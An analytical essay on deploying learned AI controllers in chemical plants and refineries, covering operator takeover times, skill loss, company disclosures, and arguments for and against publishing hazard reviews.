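### How long does an operator have?

Whether a phone call is harmless depends on how fast the column is changing. For a rising level, the time available is roughly

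t = A × Δh / (F_in − F_out).

Here A is the cross-sectional area of the column's base, and Δh is how far the level can rise before it causes trouble. F_in is the liquid flowing into the base per hour, and F_out is the liquid leaving it per hour, including what the reboiler boils off.

Take an invented column with a base of 3 m², which is about two metres across, and half a metre of room above the present level. It can hold another 1.5 m³. If the AI closes one heating valve too far, less liquid boils off. Suppose that 3 m³ an hour more now arrives than leaves. The operator has

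3 m² × 0.5 m / 3 m³ per hour = 0.5 hours,

or 30 minutes. If the AI closes both heating valves too far and the imbalance doubles to 6 m³ an hour, the operator has 15 minutes.

The operator can't spend all of that time thinking. Suppose noticing the problem takes eight minutes, phoning a colleague and getting an answer takes five, and the column needs another five to respond after someone corrects the valves.

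| Imbalance | Time available | Time to spare if the operator acts alone | Time to spare if the operator phones first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m³ per hour | 30 minutes | 17 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 6 m³ per hour | 15 minutes | 2 minutes | None: 3 minutes too late |

The operator has time to call for permission at the slower rate, and the call may prevent a mistake, but at the faster rate the operator can avoid the trouble only by acting alone. A rule that requires permission could therefore work well for years and then fail when both valves go wrong together.

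These figures assume that the operator notices the imbalance before any alarm sounds. If the first sign is an alarm halfway up the remaining half metre, the operator has only 15 minutes left instead of 30, or seven and a half instead of 15 with the faster imbalance. In the faster case, the operator would have to correct the valves within two and a half minutes of the alarm for the column to respond in time.

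An interlock may still act if the operator is too late, but the plant then has one less protection. The companies' accounts of the trial don't include the column's dimensions or flows, so an outsider can't calculate the real time margin. JSR could have calculated it easily, and the result would be a good basis for deciding which situations leave time for a call.

### What happens after the switch

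The staff told Yokogawa that if things went wrong, they could "simply stop the AI". Stopping it is probably simple, but the operator then has to run the column.

Engineers usually set up control systems so that a valve stays where it is when control switches from automatic to manual, because a sudden jump could upset the process. At Yokkaichi this would leave both heating valves in the positions the AI last chose, which may be the positions that alarmed the operator. The level would keep rising until someone moved the valves. Showing the settings that had worked in similar weather with a similar feed on the screen would help, since the operator may not have set these valves for months.

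A failure of the AI's computer or its data link to the DCS could also force an operator to take over. The operator would then need to know whether the valves hold their last positions or move to preset ones, which neither the companies' press releases nor Sakura's account explains.

There is some evidence that people have run the valves by hand since the trial. In March 2023, ENEOS Materials told the METI panel that the operating rate had been 95% or more over the year, apparently meaning the share of time that the AI was in control, according to METI's *スマート保安官民協議会高圧ガス保安部会（第 4 回） 議事録* (2023). The company also mentioned a temporary stop to replace the model after the plant had restarted. This suggests that the old version controlled the column for a while after the maintenance shutdown, which would explain why the companies could report both a new model and one that worked unchanged after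 the shutdown.

An operating rate of 95% leaves up to 18 days a year without the AI, and the 2023 minutes don't break this down. It could be a single long stop for the new model, which would be routine maintenance, or more than 400 takeovers of an hour each, which would mean that operators had to rescue the column more than once a day. The long stop is far more likely, given how satisfied everyone seems to be, but the operating rate alone can't confirm it.

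Tanoguchi of Yokogawa said in a 2023 interview with Hydrocarbon Processing that after the AI arrived "the operator did not need to do anything". But if the column ran while the AI was down, somebody must have been setting the valves. The companies' later statements cover product quality, energy and "model-related problems", but not the number of takeovers after the 35-day run. A useful count would separate planned stops from those an operator chose, and include cases in which an operator asked to stop the AI but did not stop it.

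### Less work, and less practice

The companies wrote in Yokogawa's 2023 release that the AI had removed the need for manual inputs, which reduced workload and mental stress and helped to prevent human error. JSR had already told METI's panel that operators were adjusting the valves less often. These are claims from the owner and the vendor, without measurements of stress or errors, but it is hard to dispute that operators who no longer enter valve settings can't enter them incorrectly.

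This benefit could easily outweigh some loss of skill. Suppose that one manual round in 10,000 contains a serious slip. In about 35,000 rounds a year, the operators make 3.5 such slips. If they miss one in ten of these at the next check, 0.35 a year go uncorrected. Now suppose that under AI control the operators need to take over once a year and, being out of practice, fail three times in ten, rather than the one in ten that HSE usually assumes. That gives 0.3 failures a year, slightly fewer than under manual control.

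If the operators need to take over twice a year, the figure becomes 0.6 and manual control looks safer. All these numbers are invented, and a mistake in setting a valve may be less serious than a failed takeover. But the comparison depends heavily on how often operators need to take over, which is one reason the missing takeover count matters.

Lack of skill may not have been a problem at first. The operators in the 35-day run were well prepared to take over, because they had adjusted the same valves by hand for years and had just spent three months entering the AI's settings themselves. Someone who joined the team in 2024 would not have done either.

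This will become more common as people retire. Masutani called the retirement of experienced staff one of the industry's severe challenges, and METI's case collection reports that 44% of plant companies' employees are 45 or older. Automation helps a plant cope with losing experienced staff, but they are also the ones who know what to do when the automation stops working.

In the same collection, the power company Kansai Electric reports that new technology has made work at its power plants more efficient and improved its quality overall. But the company still relies on veterans' know-how to deal with accidents, and it worries that technical ability will decline as it automates more routine work. It has started writing manuals that note the important points of a job as well as the steps. This is one company's experience with power plants, and it doesn't measure how quickly operators lose a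 skill. The concern applies at least as much to a distillation column, where a manual can't easily convey how two valves affect each other in cold weather.

People may also learn from the AI. One Yokkaichi employee told Yokogawa that humans could gain new know-how by watching its unexpected valve operations. But operators learn less by watching than by doing, especially if they can't see why the AI made a particular move. Planned stops give them some real practice. If the column ran for all 18 days that the 2023 operating rate allows, the operators made as many as 1,750 rounds of adjustments by hand, though one shift might have done most of them and another none.

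The companies don't mention takeover drills in their accounts of the project. Operators could practise on the companies' simulator of this column, which was used to train the AI. An instructor could have the simulated controller close both heating valves during a rainstorm, without warning the shift, and record how long the operators took to notice, whether they phoned anyone, and how much room was left in the column when they got the level under control.

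## What have other operators and vendors disclosed?

The closest comparison to Yokkaichi is another butadiene unit, at ENEOS Corporation's refinery in Kawasaki. ENEOS Corporation developed its learned controller with Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company. METI subsidised this project, as it did the separate one at ENEOS Materials. Outside Japan, Yokogawa has put learned controllers into a Saudi gas plant, and Honeywell has tried an AI system at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi.

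### A signal for unfamiliar conditions

ENEOS Corporation's reliability assessment is example 5-1 in the Liaison Council's summary. The example doesn't specify the unit, but it probably covers the system that ran the Kawasaki butadiene unit later that year. The companies designed that system for closed-loop mode from the start, but kept the interlocks and safety valves in place and had an operator monitor the plant.

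The controller uses supervised regression rather than reinforcement learning. It learns from past records to predict a number, such as a future flow rate or product property, and then looks for settings that should give good results. A chart in Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) shows that the controller predicted a product measurement would exceed its upper limit if nobody acted, and adjusted the unit to keep the measurement in range.

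Past records can mislead a program that learns from them. If operators always open a cooling valve when a column gets hot, the records will show open valves alongside high temperatures, and a naive program could wrongly predict that opening the valve heats the column. In a simulator, engineers can isolate the valve's effect by moving it while everything else stays the same. Preferred Networks added simulated data to the plant's records, but it doesn't say how much or what the simulations covered.

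Searching for the best settings creates a second problem. If the program's predictions are accurate for ordinary conditions but far too optimistic for some combination of settings that the operators never used, the search will tend to pick that combination because its predicted results are so good.

This makes the most unusual requirement in example 5-1 valuable. The program must output "this is an unknown field" when the plant leaves the range covered in training. The companies limit how often it may miss such conditions but set no limit on false alarms.

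An example with invented numbers shows why both mistakes matter. Suppose conditions are unfamiliar for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours, and the program misses 5% of those hours. The AI would then run for about four hours a year in unfamiliar conditions without a signal. If the program also gives the signal during 2% of the familiar hours, it adds about 173 hours of false signals. That is about twice the 83 hours of correct signals, and operators would soon stop paying attention.

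The summary also does not describe what happens after a signal. The AI might hold its last settings, hand control of the valves to an operator or return them to ordinary control loops. Holding the last settings could be dangerous if conditions were changing quickly. A handover would be harder than at Yokkaichi because the Kawasaki system adjusts many more valves.

### From two days to continuous operation

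According to METI's case collection, ENEOS Corporation began with a limited proof of concept to judge its AI vendor's technology and whether the idea was feasible. It then planned to alternate between improving the model and trying it on the real plant. This quickly reveals problems that a simulator leaves out, but each round produces a new version of the program, which someone must review under management of change. ENEOS hasn't published the number of rounds or the checks between them.

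In December 2021, the companies announced that the AI had run the butadiene unit for two consecutive days, monitoring 25 important factors, including temperatures and pressures, and adjusting 12 valves. By the calculation used for Yokkaichi's 840 hours, 48 hours without a dangerous failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that such failures happen no more than once every 16 hours on average. That is almost no evidence of safety, but the trial may have been a prudent first step, since staff can watch a unit very closely for two days.

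Continuous operation started in January 2023, after repeated tests. ENEOS Corporation (2023) describes a system that uses 363 sensors for its predictions, monitors 13 key factors and adjusts nine valves. The earlier trial had 25 factors and 12 valves, and the company doesn't explain the difference. It might have taken some valves away from the AI or counted differently.

A hazard review team would want to know which, because the number of interactions grows faster than the number of valves. With *n* valves there are

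*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs. Two valves make one pair, nine make 36 and 12 make 66. If each valve in a pair can be too far open or too far closed, the team has four combinations to consider for Yokkaichi's two valves and 144 for Kawasaki's nine. Many will be harmless, but somebody has to establish that.

The companies' next unit was the atmospheric distillation unit, which makes the first separation of crude oil into products such as naphtha and diesel. This is refinery equipment, so it offers only a comparison with chemical plants. The unit is hardest to operate when the refinery switches crudes, because the new oil has a different composition and temperatures and flows throughout the unit have to change.

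ENEOS Corporation left crude switching until later. In March 2023, it told the METI panel that the AI could nearly keep the unit stable in steady operation and that attempts at switching crude would begin in April, according to METI's minutes. Continuous operation followed in January 2024, with the AI monitoring 24 key factors and adjusting 13 valves on a unit with as many as 930 sensors (ENEOS Corporation, 2024). The company's announcement that May includes a chart of the AI keeping the unit under control during a crude switch.

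Thirteen valves make 78 pairs, or 312 combinations by the same count. Having that many valves to control could also overwhelm an operator who had to take over. If checking and setting each valve took 30 seconds, all thirteen would take six and a half minutes, and the first might need changing again by then. It would help a great deal if the AI only chose targets for ordinary control loops, because those loops could keep running without it. The companies say the AI "adjusts" valves, which doesn't make clear whether it sets the openings directly.

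Both systems still seem to be in use. In slides for the METI panel in February 2024, ENEOS Corporation (2024) described the AI on the butadiene unit as constantly in use. An undated ENEOS page, *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reports regular operation on both units. None of the company's accounts gives an operating rate or the number of takeovers, though ENEOS Materials gave the same panel an operating rate for Yokkaichi.

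The companies have planned since 2021 to extend the system to other refineries. ENEOS Holdings' *The Future Pioneered by the ENEOS Group* (2026) names only Kawasaki as a site for automated operation. Its mention of nine refineries refers to AI for maintenance, not to that extension.

### Two systems that advise operators

Chiyoda, a Japanese engineering company, also built an AI for switching crude oil at a refinery, but its system only proposes settings. The system is one of 12 cases in the Liaison Council's draft casebook, *プラントにおける先進的AI事例集（案）* (2020).

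Chiyoda says it used a simulator because plants follow fairly fixed rules, and even decades of operation cover few combinations of settings. It generated the missing combinations in the simulator and used real data to correct the results.

The company also gave the refinery a short argument that operators who relied too much on the AI would lose time but would not create a safety problem. It gave two reasons: Chiyoda had limited the AI to proposing settings within the equipment's normal range, and the AI had no effect on the refinery's own safety functions.

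This is one of the few public arguments that address over-reliance. It is stronger for an extreme proposal than for several ordinary-looking settings that are wrong in combination. Such settings might require the safety functions to act more often, and Chiyoda would need to count those occasions to show that the only harm from over-reliance is lost time.

In the same casebook, the ministries list extensive automation of safety work among the problems that AI does not easily solve. They write that before AI replaces human judgement, companies need to analyse the risk of injury and economic loss from its mistakes and prepare ways to reduce that risk. They published this in 2020, when ENEOS Corporation was already working towards automatic operation.

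Mitsui Chemicals worked with NEC, the public research institute AIST and Omega Simulation to develop a reinforcement-learning system that is trained on a simulator and recommends operating conditions. According to METI's minutes, the partners tried it on a real plant built for training, which is an unusual intermediate step. With the AI's guidance, changing the plant's production rate took about 40% less time than operators usually needed.

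A training plant has real valves, sensors and delays, but staff can disturb it on purpose without risking a production unit. For example, they could make a valve stick halfway through a change of rate and see what the AI recommends. Mitsui reported the time saved but did not mention any such test. In March 2023 it was preparing a version for a production plant and hoped to finish this work within the next fiscal year.

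### Several controllers at a gas plant

Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its AI agents were running at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents are learned controllers based on FKDPP, the algorithm used at Yokkaichi, and they directly control the acid gas removal unit. Fadhili processes natural gas, so it too is a comparison from outside the chemical industry.

Such a unit removes hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous, and carbon dioxide from the gas. A solution of chemicals called amines absorbs both in one column. Steam then heats the solution in a second column to drive them out, and the solution returns to the first. *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco’s Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports that the plant has used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power since the installation, with less manual intervention.

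These savings need to be judged against a safety limit, because a unit with too little amine or steam can leave hydrogen sulphide in the gas. The AI may have only removed waste, if operators were using far more of both than they needed, or it may have moved the unit closer to the point where the gas fails its specification. Published before-and-after figures for the hydrogen sulphide left in the gas would show which happened.

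Yokogawa introduced the agents in three phases, adding sections of the unit until the AI controlled its core process. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that Yokogawa first built a simulator to train the agents, then evaluated their "reliability and validity", and finally connected them to the plant's DCS to use existing safety functions. A detailed evaluation was still under way when the companies announced the milestone in October 2025.

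Adding one section at a time limits how much can go wrong at first, but it also changes the conditions for the agents already in place. An agent that learned to control its section while people or PID loops ran the next one might then have to work beside another agent. If the solution needs two more tonnes of steam an hour and two agents each add two, the unit gets twice the extra steam it needs, even though each agent's choice was reasonable on its own. Yokogawa calls the agents coordinated, so it may have trained them together to avoid this. If so, the reliability check should also have covered the whole group, including what the others do when one stops.

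The order of work at Fadhili resembles Yokkaichi's, but responsibility seems to be divided differently. At Yokkaichi, the plant's owner, JSR, evaluated the safety of the system. At Fadhili, the only evaluation described before the agents went live was Yokogawa's, though Aramco may well have carried out its own. Since 2023, Yokogawa has also offered a consulting service that covers safety, implementation and maintenance (Yokogawa's 2023 release), so a customer could get both the controller and much of its safety advice from the same company.

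### An AI for the control room

Borouge's petrochemical complex at Ruwais, in Abu Dhabi, is harder to classify. *Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE* (Honeywell IAC, 2025) describes a proof of concept for autonomous operations, which the two companies announced in June 2025. By January 2026, they had completed it in a live production environment. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Borouge advances AI operations at Ruwais facility* reports that the system could raise efficiency by up to 20% and cut downtime by 20%. These figures are estimates, unlike the savings reported from operation at Fadhili.

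Honeywell (2026) introduced the resulting product, Experion Cognition, in June. It makes "recommendations and automated decisions", which could cover anything from changing a display to closing a valve. Borouge was still assessing whether to use it more widely. The Ruwais trial used AI in a working petrochemical complex, but it isn't clear whether the AI moved any valves.

At Yokkaichi, FKDPP took over routine adjustments, and the operators were the fallback if something went wrong. Honeywell's models, by contrast, are meant to act on operators' behalf during process anomalies, according to Industry EMEA's *Honeywell launches Experion Cognition platform*. If the AI rather than an operator responds to an alarm, the plant can't use HSE's one-in-ten failure rate for people. It has to work out how often the AI fails, and whether an operator who is no longer expected to act first would still step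 in when it does.

The same product line might also give operators more time. In pilots of Honeywell's Operations Assistant, the AI predicted alarm incidents five to ten minutes ahead on average, according to ChemXplore's *Honeywell launches Experion Cognition for autonomous control rooms at Borouge Ruwais*. In the earlier example of a column filling up, ten more minutes would have been enough for the slower responses to work. But this average covers only the incidents that the AI predicted. An operator also needs to know how many incidents it missed, since those come with no extra warning, and how many of its predictions were false.

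### The cases side by side

The table compares the cases on the same questions. "Not stated" means that the answer does not appear in the accounts discussed here, though the companies may have given it elsewhere or in private. Mitsui Chemicals is omitted because its reported results come from a training plant. The list of cases is also incomplete, since other vendors, such as Imubit, sell closed-loop AI to refineries.

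| | Yokkaichi | Kawasaki | Fadhili | Ruwais | Chiyoda's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of plant | Chemical plant | Petrochemical unit and crude oil unit at a refinery | Gas plant | Petrochemical complex | Refinery |
| AI's role | Closed loop, two valves | Closed loop, nine and 13 valves | Closed loop, several agents | Recommendations and automated decisions; control of valves not stated | Advisory |
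| Latest known status | Routine use | Regular use on both units | Running, with evaluation under way (October 2025) | Proof of concept complete; wider use under assessment (June 2026) | Listed as a success (2020) |
| Review method named | Japanese reliability assessment, for the advisory version | Japanese reliability assessment, for a closed-loop design | Check of "reliability and validity"; method not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
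| Who carried it out | Yokogawa and JSR; JSR for the later safety evaluation | ENEOS Corporation and Preferred Networks | Yokogawa | Not stated | Not stated |
| What was simulated | The column, for training | Extra data for training; details not stated | The plant, for training | Not stated | Combinations of settings missing from the records |
| Time in advisory mode | Six months | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Advisory throughout |
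| Limits and independent protection | Rule-based limits, alarms, interlocks | Safe output range, interlocks, safety valves | Existing safety functions, through the DCS | Not stated | Limits on proposals; refinery's safety functions unchanged |
| How operators could intervene | Switch the AI off and set the valves | They monitor the plant; means of intervention not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Decide whether to use a proposal |
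| Analysis released | Reliability assessment; hazard review not stated | Reliability assessment; hazard review not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

No company in the table names a HAZOP or any other hazard review of the plant. The only methods they name are the two reliability assessments of the AI components. In four of the five cases, the companies mention some form of limit or existing protection, but they give no number an outsider could check, such as the highest valve opening allowed or the level at which an interlock trips.

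Yokkaichi has the fullest column, partly because it has been running for years and its staff have given talks and interviews. But it is also the only one with a published figure for how long the AI ran in advisory mode before taking control. Publishing that figure would reveal nothing about a company's process or algorithm, so ENEOS Corporation and Aramco could presumably publish theirs with little risk.

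### What companies choose to announce

Companies readily publish the size of the system and what it saves. They have disclosed that the Kawasaki crude unit has 930 sensors, for example, but not what the AI does if one fails. Having more sensors could make the system safer or less safe, since they give the AI more chances to notice a contradiction but also more readings that can be wrong.

Several operators and vendors also claim to be first. ENEOS Corporation called its two-day run the first in Japan at a petrochemical plant and later, citing the consulting firm Globe-ing, called its work on the crude unit a world first. Borouge describes its project as an industry first. Yokogawa and JSR made their world-first claim for Yokkaichi in March 2022, a few months after ENEOS Corporation and Preferred Networks announced that their AI adjusted 12 valves. These claims might all be true if "first"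 is defined narrowly enough, for example by counting only long runs. They are of little use to a safety reviewer, except as a reminder that each system had little operating experience behind it.

The more useful facts mostly come from documents that the companies prepared for the government. ENEOS Corporation's signal for unfamiliar conditions appears in the ministries' summary but in none of its three press releases with Preferred Networks. JSR told a METI panel that the column's level swung during advisory operation, but the companies left this out of their announcement of the 35-day run. Chiyoda's argument about over-reliance comes from the ministries' casebook. The Japanese cases may look more open than Fadhili and Ruwais largely because METI paid for some of the work and asked the companies to report on it.

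Even these documents are biased towards projects that went well. The ministries introduce all 12 cases in the 2020 casebook as successes, and a company that abandoned a learned controller after poor results in advisory mode would have little reason to issue a press release. Five cases without a reported accident are therefore weak evidence about how often such trials go wrong.

The missing answers are also weak evidence that no assessment was done. ENEOS Corporation's announcements of 2021, 2023 and 2024 don't mention a safety assessment, but the ministries had published the company's reliability assessment in March 2021, nine months before the first announcement.

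## Why are the hazard reviews themselves not published?

Companies rarely publish a HAZOP, partly because the law seldom requires it. The main chemical safety rules in the US, the EU and Japan give some people the right to read a hazard review or a summary of one. None of these rules specifically requires a company to tell the public that an AI now controls part of a plant.

### Who may read a hazard review

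US employees have some of the strongest rights to see hazard reviews. Under the process safety rule reproduced in eCFR, employees and their representatives may see the hazard analysis and any other information the rule requires their employer to record. This includes trade secrets, though the employer can set conditions such as a confidentiality agreement. An operator at a US plant could therefore read what the HAZOP team wrote about a learned controller, but might not be free to show it to a neighbour. The employer must keep the analysis for the life of the process, so an employee who joined years after a trial could still read it.

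Neighbours get much less information. Plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals must submit a plan to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under its separate Risk Management Program. EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule* requires them to revise the plan every five years. Most of the plan is public. It lists major hazards and types of control. It also gives the date of the latest change that went through management of change, but the plant doesn't have to describe that change. A 35-day trial could begin and end between two submissions.

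eCFR's *Other Requirements* adds a right for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of the fence. They can ask the plant for the names of its chemicals, its five-year accident history and its emergency arrangements, among other things. They can't ask for the hazard analysis. The nearest thing on the list is certain safety recommendations that the plant declined, with its reasons. Some of these concern gaps between the codes a process was built to and the current versions. If a current code called for a separate level transmitter, for instance, and the plant had decided against one, its neighbours could find out why.

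Nobody can insist on this yet, because eCFR lists a May 2027 deadline for these 2024 provisions, and they may be removed before then. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposes to publish the basic information on the agency's website and drop the declined recommendations. It puts the cost of the 2024 information-sharing rules at $12.8 million a year. EPA introduced public requests in 2017, dropped them in 2019 and restored them in a narrower form in 2024, so this would be its third reversal in under ten years. In November, The Atlanta Focal's *EPA Proposal Could Weaken Chemical Safety Transparency Two Years After BioLab Fire* (2026) still described the change as a proposal.

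The EU's Seveso III Directive of 2012 requires operators of sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances to write a safety report, which anyone may ask to see. The report describes possible major accidents and what could trigger them. The operator can ask the authorities to withhold parts of it for reasons such as public security or commercial confidentiality. If they agree, the public gets an amended version, which may be only a non-technical summary. EU law requires authorities to interpret these exceptions narrowly and weigh them against the public interest in disclosure.

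A safety report doesn't have to include the HAZOP worksheets, and it might not mention an AI either. The operator must review the report before any modification that could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards. But the operator could argue that a new controller for two valves has no such consequences, because the interlocks and relief valves stay the same. If the authorities agreed, the report would stay as it was. Whether the public hears about the AI would then depend on this judgement about its consequences, which an outsider might want to check.

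If the change at Yokkaichi had needed the governor's permission under the High Pressure Gas Safety Act, the prefecture would have held an application, and a resident could have requested it under the local disclosure ordinance. Such ordinances generally exempt information whose release would harm a company's competitive position, unless people need it to protect life or health. But the new software may well have needed no permit, in which case there would be no application to request.

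The industry ministry (METI) subsidised the butadiene controller and publicised it, but the subsidy did not lead to a published hazard review. METI's case collection covers ten of the 31 subsidised projects and gives the controller one page. The collection is meant to show managers what the technology can do and help other companies adopt it. It mentions no duty to publish a safety analysis. The companies may have given a fuller report privately to the ministry or to the body that administered the subsidy.

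### Trade secrets

A HAZOP contains a lot that a competitor would like to know, such as flows, equipment layouts and how close to its limits the plant runs. Most of this can come out without destroying the argument. Here is an invented HAZOP record, before and after redaction:

| | Internal record | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Transmitter LT-204 reads 12 points low | A level transmitter reads too low |
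| Consequence | AI holds valve FV-118 at 35%; column fills in 22 minutes | The controller holds liquid back and the column fills |
| Safeguard | Trip on LT-207 at 90% closes the feed valve | A trip on a separate transmitter stops the feed |
| Reasoning | Operator needs 18 minutes, which leaves only four | The operator has less than 1.5 times the time needed, so the team relies on the trip |

The published version contains no settings or equipment numbers, but it still shows that the team considered a false reading, that the trip has its own transmitter and that the operator is not the main defence.

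Japan's seven reliability assessments show that competitors can publish structured summaries. Yokogawa and JGC each developed a program to predict pipe wall thickness, and the Liaison Council's summary gives the inputs, the type of learning and the errors to avoid for both. JGC's entry has a circle in place of its warning time in hours, so readers know that there is a time limit but not what it is. In METI's case collection, JGC even explained which algorithms were best at finding unusually fast corrosion, which would probably help a rival more than an accident scenario would.

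These were assessments of AI components, and a HAZOP reveals more about a plant. Still, comments in the case collection from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, another company in the subsidy programme, suggest that secrecy is partly a habit. The company said that Japanese companies tend to resist sharing information even with their partners. It said foreign companies in a consortium share problems and solutions freely because they have worked out what has to stay secret. This is one company's impression, but it fits the redacted example, where only a few numbers and labels had to be removed.

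### Sabotage

Security is a more serious objection to publication. A good HAZOP is close to a list of ways to cause an accident, with notes on what would stop each one. If the controller, alarm and interlock all depended on the same transmitter, that would be the most useful finding for both a worried neighbour and an attacker.

When EPA dropped public requests in 2019, it relied on a US Department of Justice assessment from 2000, which found that gathering scattered public data in one place helps criminals choose targets. In a comment on the 2026 proposal, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, likewise warns that too much transparency can help terrorists and hostile states. But the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI, 2026) argues in its own comment that EPA has not justified the new limits and that they would put first responders, workers and nearby communities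 at unnecessary risk.

There is little evidence that disclosure has led to attacks. EPA cites a database of 84 intentional incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries, which contains no terrorist attack on a North American process plant after the 1970s. Even while proposing to cut back disclosure, the agency says it knows of no new data linking public access to more crime. However, this evidence comes from a system that releases chemical names and accident histories, so it can't show that full HAZOPs would be safe to publish, and some caution is reasonable.

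A plant can leave equipment numbers, trip settings and network layouts out of a published review, and can fix a weakness before describing it. Information that is still too sensitive for the internet can be made available in person, as the US does with companies' estimates of the harm that hypothetical accidents could do to the public. eCFR's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* covers these estimates. According to EPA, people can read them in federal reading rooms, for up to ten plants a year plus any that could affect the area where they live or work. EPA also admits that the rooms are few and generally far from the communities concerned, a problem that a reading room in Yokkaichi's city hall would avoid.

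### Lawsuits and candour

A hazard review can prove that a company knew about a danger, and a rejected recommendation looks very bad after an accident. Withholding the review doesn't remove this legal risk, because US employers have to keep their hazard analyses, and courts and investigators can demand them after an accident. Publishing the review mainly makes it more likely that somebody asks about the danger before an accident happens.

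A better reason for keeping the reviews private is candour. An engineer who expected to be quoted in a newspaper might not write "We don't know what the controller would do here", which could be the most valuable sentence in a HAZOP. A company can avoid most of this problem by keeping the worksheets private and publishing a summary once the team has finished, but it would still have to resist leaving out awkward admissions like this one.

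### Is one site's HAZOP any use elsewhere?

Much of a HAZOP applies only to the plant it was written for. A team that copied another site's worksheet could easily overlook a pipe that only its own plant has. But some faults can happen at any plant. Yokkaichi and Kawasaki both have an AI on a butadiene unit, and the level transmitter on any column can drift.

Suppose five sites have the same hidden problem, and each HAZOP team has an 80% chance of finding it. If the teams keep their findings private, the chance that at least one site misses the problem is

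1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67,

or about two in three. If they share their findings, the problem goes unnoticed only when all five teams miss it, which has a probability of

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003,

or about one in 3,000. Real teams would not be this independent, especially if they took advice from the same vendor, so the benefit would be smaller. It could still be large, and sharing a finding costs very little compared with a HAZOP.

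Rejected designs would be particularly useful to share. Suppose a company let its AI control a third valve in the simulator, then dropped the design because a simulated steam failure emptied the column. The company would have no reason to announce this, and another company might discover the same problem on a real column. JSR made a rare exception when it told METI about an early model that let the level swing too much.

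People who live near a plant want to know whether anyone considered the accident that worries them. Without a summary, they can't tell whether the company studied, say, a drifting transmitter and found a good answer or never thought of it, because in either case it could truthfully announce that it had carried out a safety review. Trials are also hard to compare. For example, the companies at Yokkaichi and Fadhili both mention existing safety functions, but an outsider can't tell whether these share sensors with the AI.

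A published summary can help readers even where an entry is blank. In another of the seven Japanese examples, Yokogawa assessed a program that judges when catalysts have deteriorated, and the summary has only a dash under risk avoidance. A reader who knows of a catalyst whose failure could be dangerous can ask why, which they couldn't do if the gap were in a HAZOP they had never seen.

### Are regulators and insurers enough?

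One could reply that the reviews should go to regulators and insurers rather than the public. They can read the whole review, visit the control room and question the team, and would probably notice a shared transmitter sooner than most residents. Under the Risk Management Program, US officials may enter a plant and see the documents behind its plan. The guidance attached to the process safety rule also lists insurance and enforcement officials among the users of a plant's safety information. Insurers have another reason to read carefully because they may have to pay for the damage.

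This arrangement works only if somebody examines the reviews. Officials choose plants to audit using criteria that include accident history, location, the quantity of chemicals and random selection. The criteria don't include a new kind of controller, so a plant with a clean record could run an AI for years without being audited. EPA also believes that some plants don't check their own compliance adequately, yet it is considering whether to abolish or narrow the rule that makes a plant bring in an outside auditor after an accident. Insurers care most about the losses they cover, and a policy that pays for a damaged column and lost production may not cover everything that matters to people living nearby.

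None of the company accounts discussed here, which cover Yokkaichi, Kawasaki, Fadhili, Ruwais and Chiyoda's refinery system, mentions a regulator or insurer reviewing the plant's hazards before the AI started running. Japanese officials subsidised the Yokkaichi trial and heard its results, but neither role required them to check the column's interlocks. Private reviews may well exist, but a company that wants the public to rely on a regulator's judgement should at least name the regulator and say when it did the review.

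In an overview of their AI guideline, FDMA and the other Japanese ministries list the difficulty of explaining AI safety to local governments and residents among the problems they want to solve. EPA concluded in 2000 that publishing risk management plans would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents.

US audits of these plans suggest a way to combine expert review with public access. According to the eCFR, the public can read the officials' findings and the company's replies, subject to the same restrictions as other information under the program. Residents can therefore learn, without seeing the supporting documents, that an official found a problem and the company refused to fix it.

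### What a one-page disclosure could look like

The form below is an illustration, and the plant and all the answers are invented.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What changed? | A learned controller now sets two heating valves that operators used to set by hand |
| Who approves each move? | Operators did for six months; nobody has since 1 March |
| Who reviewed the hazards? | A HAZOP team of seven, led by an engineer from another site, reviewed the version now in use in January |
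| What are the worst outcomes considered? | The column overfills, boils dry or exceeds its pressure limit |
| What would prevent them? | Automatic trips that share no sensors or computers with the controller; relief valves also protect against high pressure |
| Which faults did engineers simulate? | 24, including false level readings, stuck valves and loss of steam. The controller made three of them worse, and the plant now switches it off when it detects any of those three |
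| Who can stop the AI? | Any operator, without asking first |
| Is there time to take over? | Not in the fastest scenario, where the plant relies on a trip |
| What did the team reject? | Control of a third valve, because a simulated steam failure emptied the column |
| What has happened since 1 March? | In 12 months, nine takeovers, two level alarms and no trips. In the 12 months before the AI was installed, 14 level alarms and one trip |
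| Who outside the company has read the full review? | The insurer, in February. No regulator has asked for it |
| What does this page leave out? | Equipment numbers, trip settings and network layout, for security; the controller's scoring formula, as a trade secret |
| When will it be updated? | After every new version of the controller and every trip |

A company that had done a thorough review would already have most of these answers. Some are unflattering, such as the three simulated faults that the controller made worse, but disclosing them would give an outsider more reason to trust the rest. An attacker would learn that the trips are separate from the controller, which makes the plant a less attractive target. The most sensitive answer is probably that operators can't always take over in time, and a company could reasonably withhold it until it had tested the trip.

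Outsiders would still have to take the company's word for all of this. But employees at a US plant could compare the page with the hazard review itself, which would make a false answer risky.
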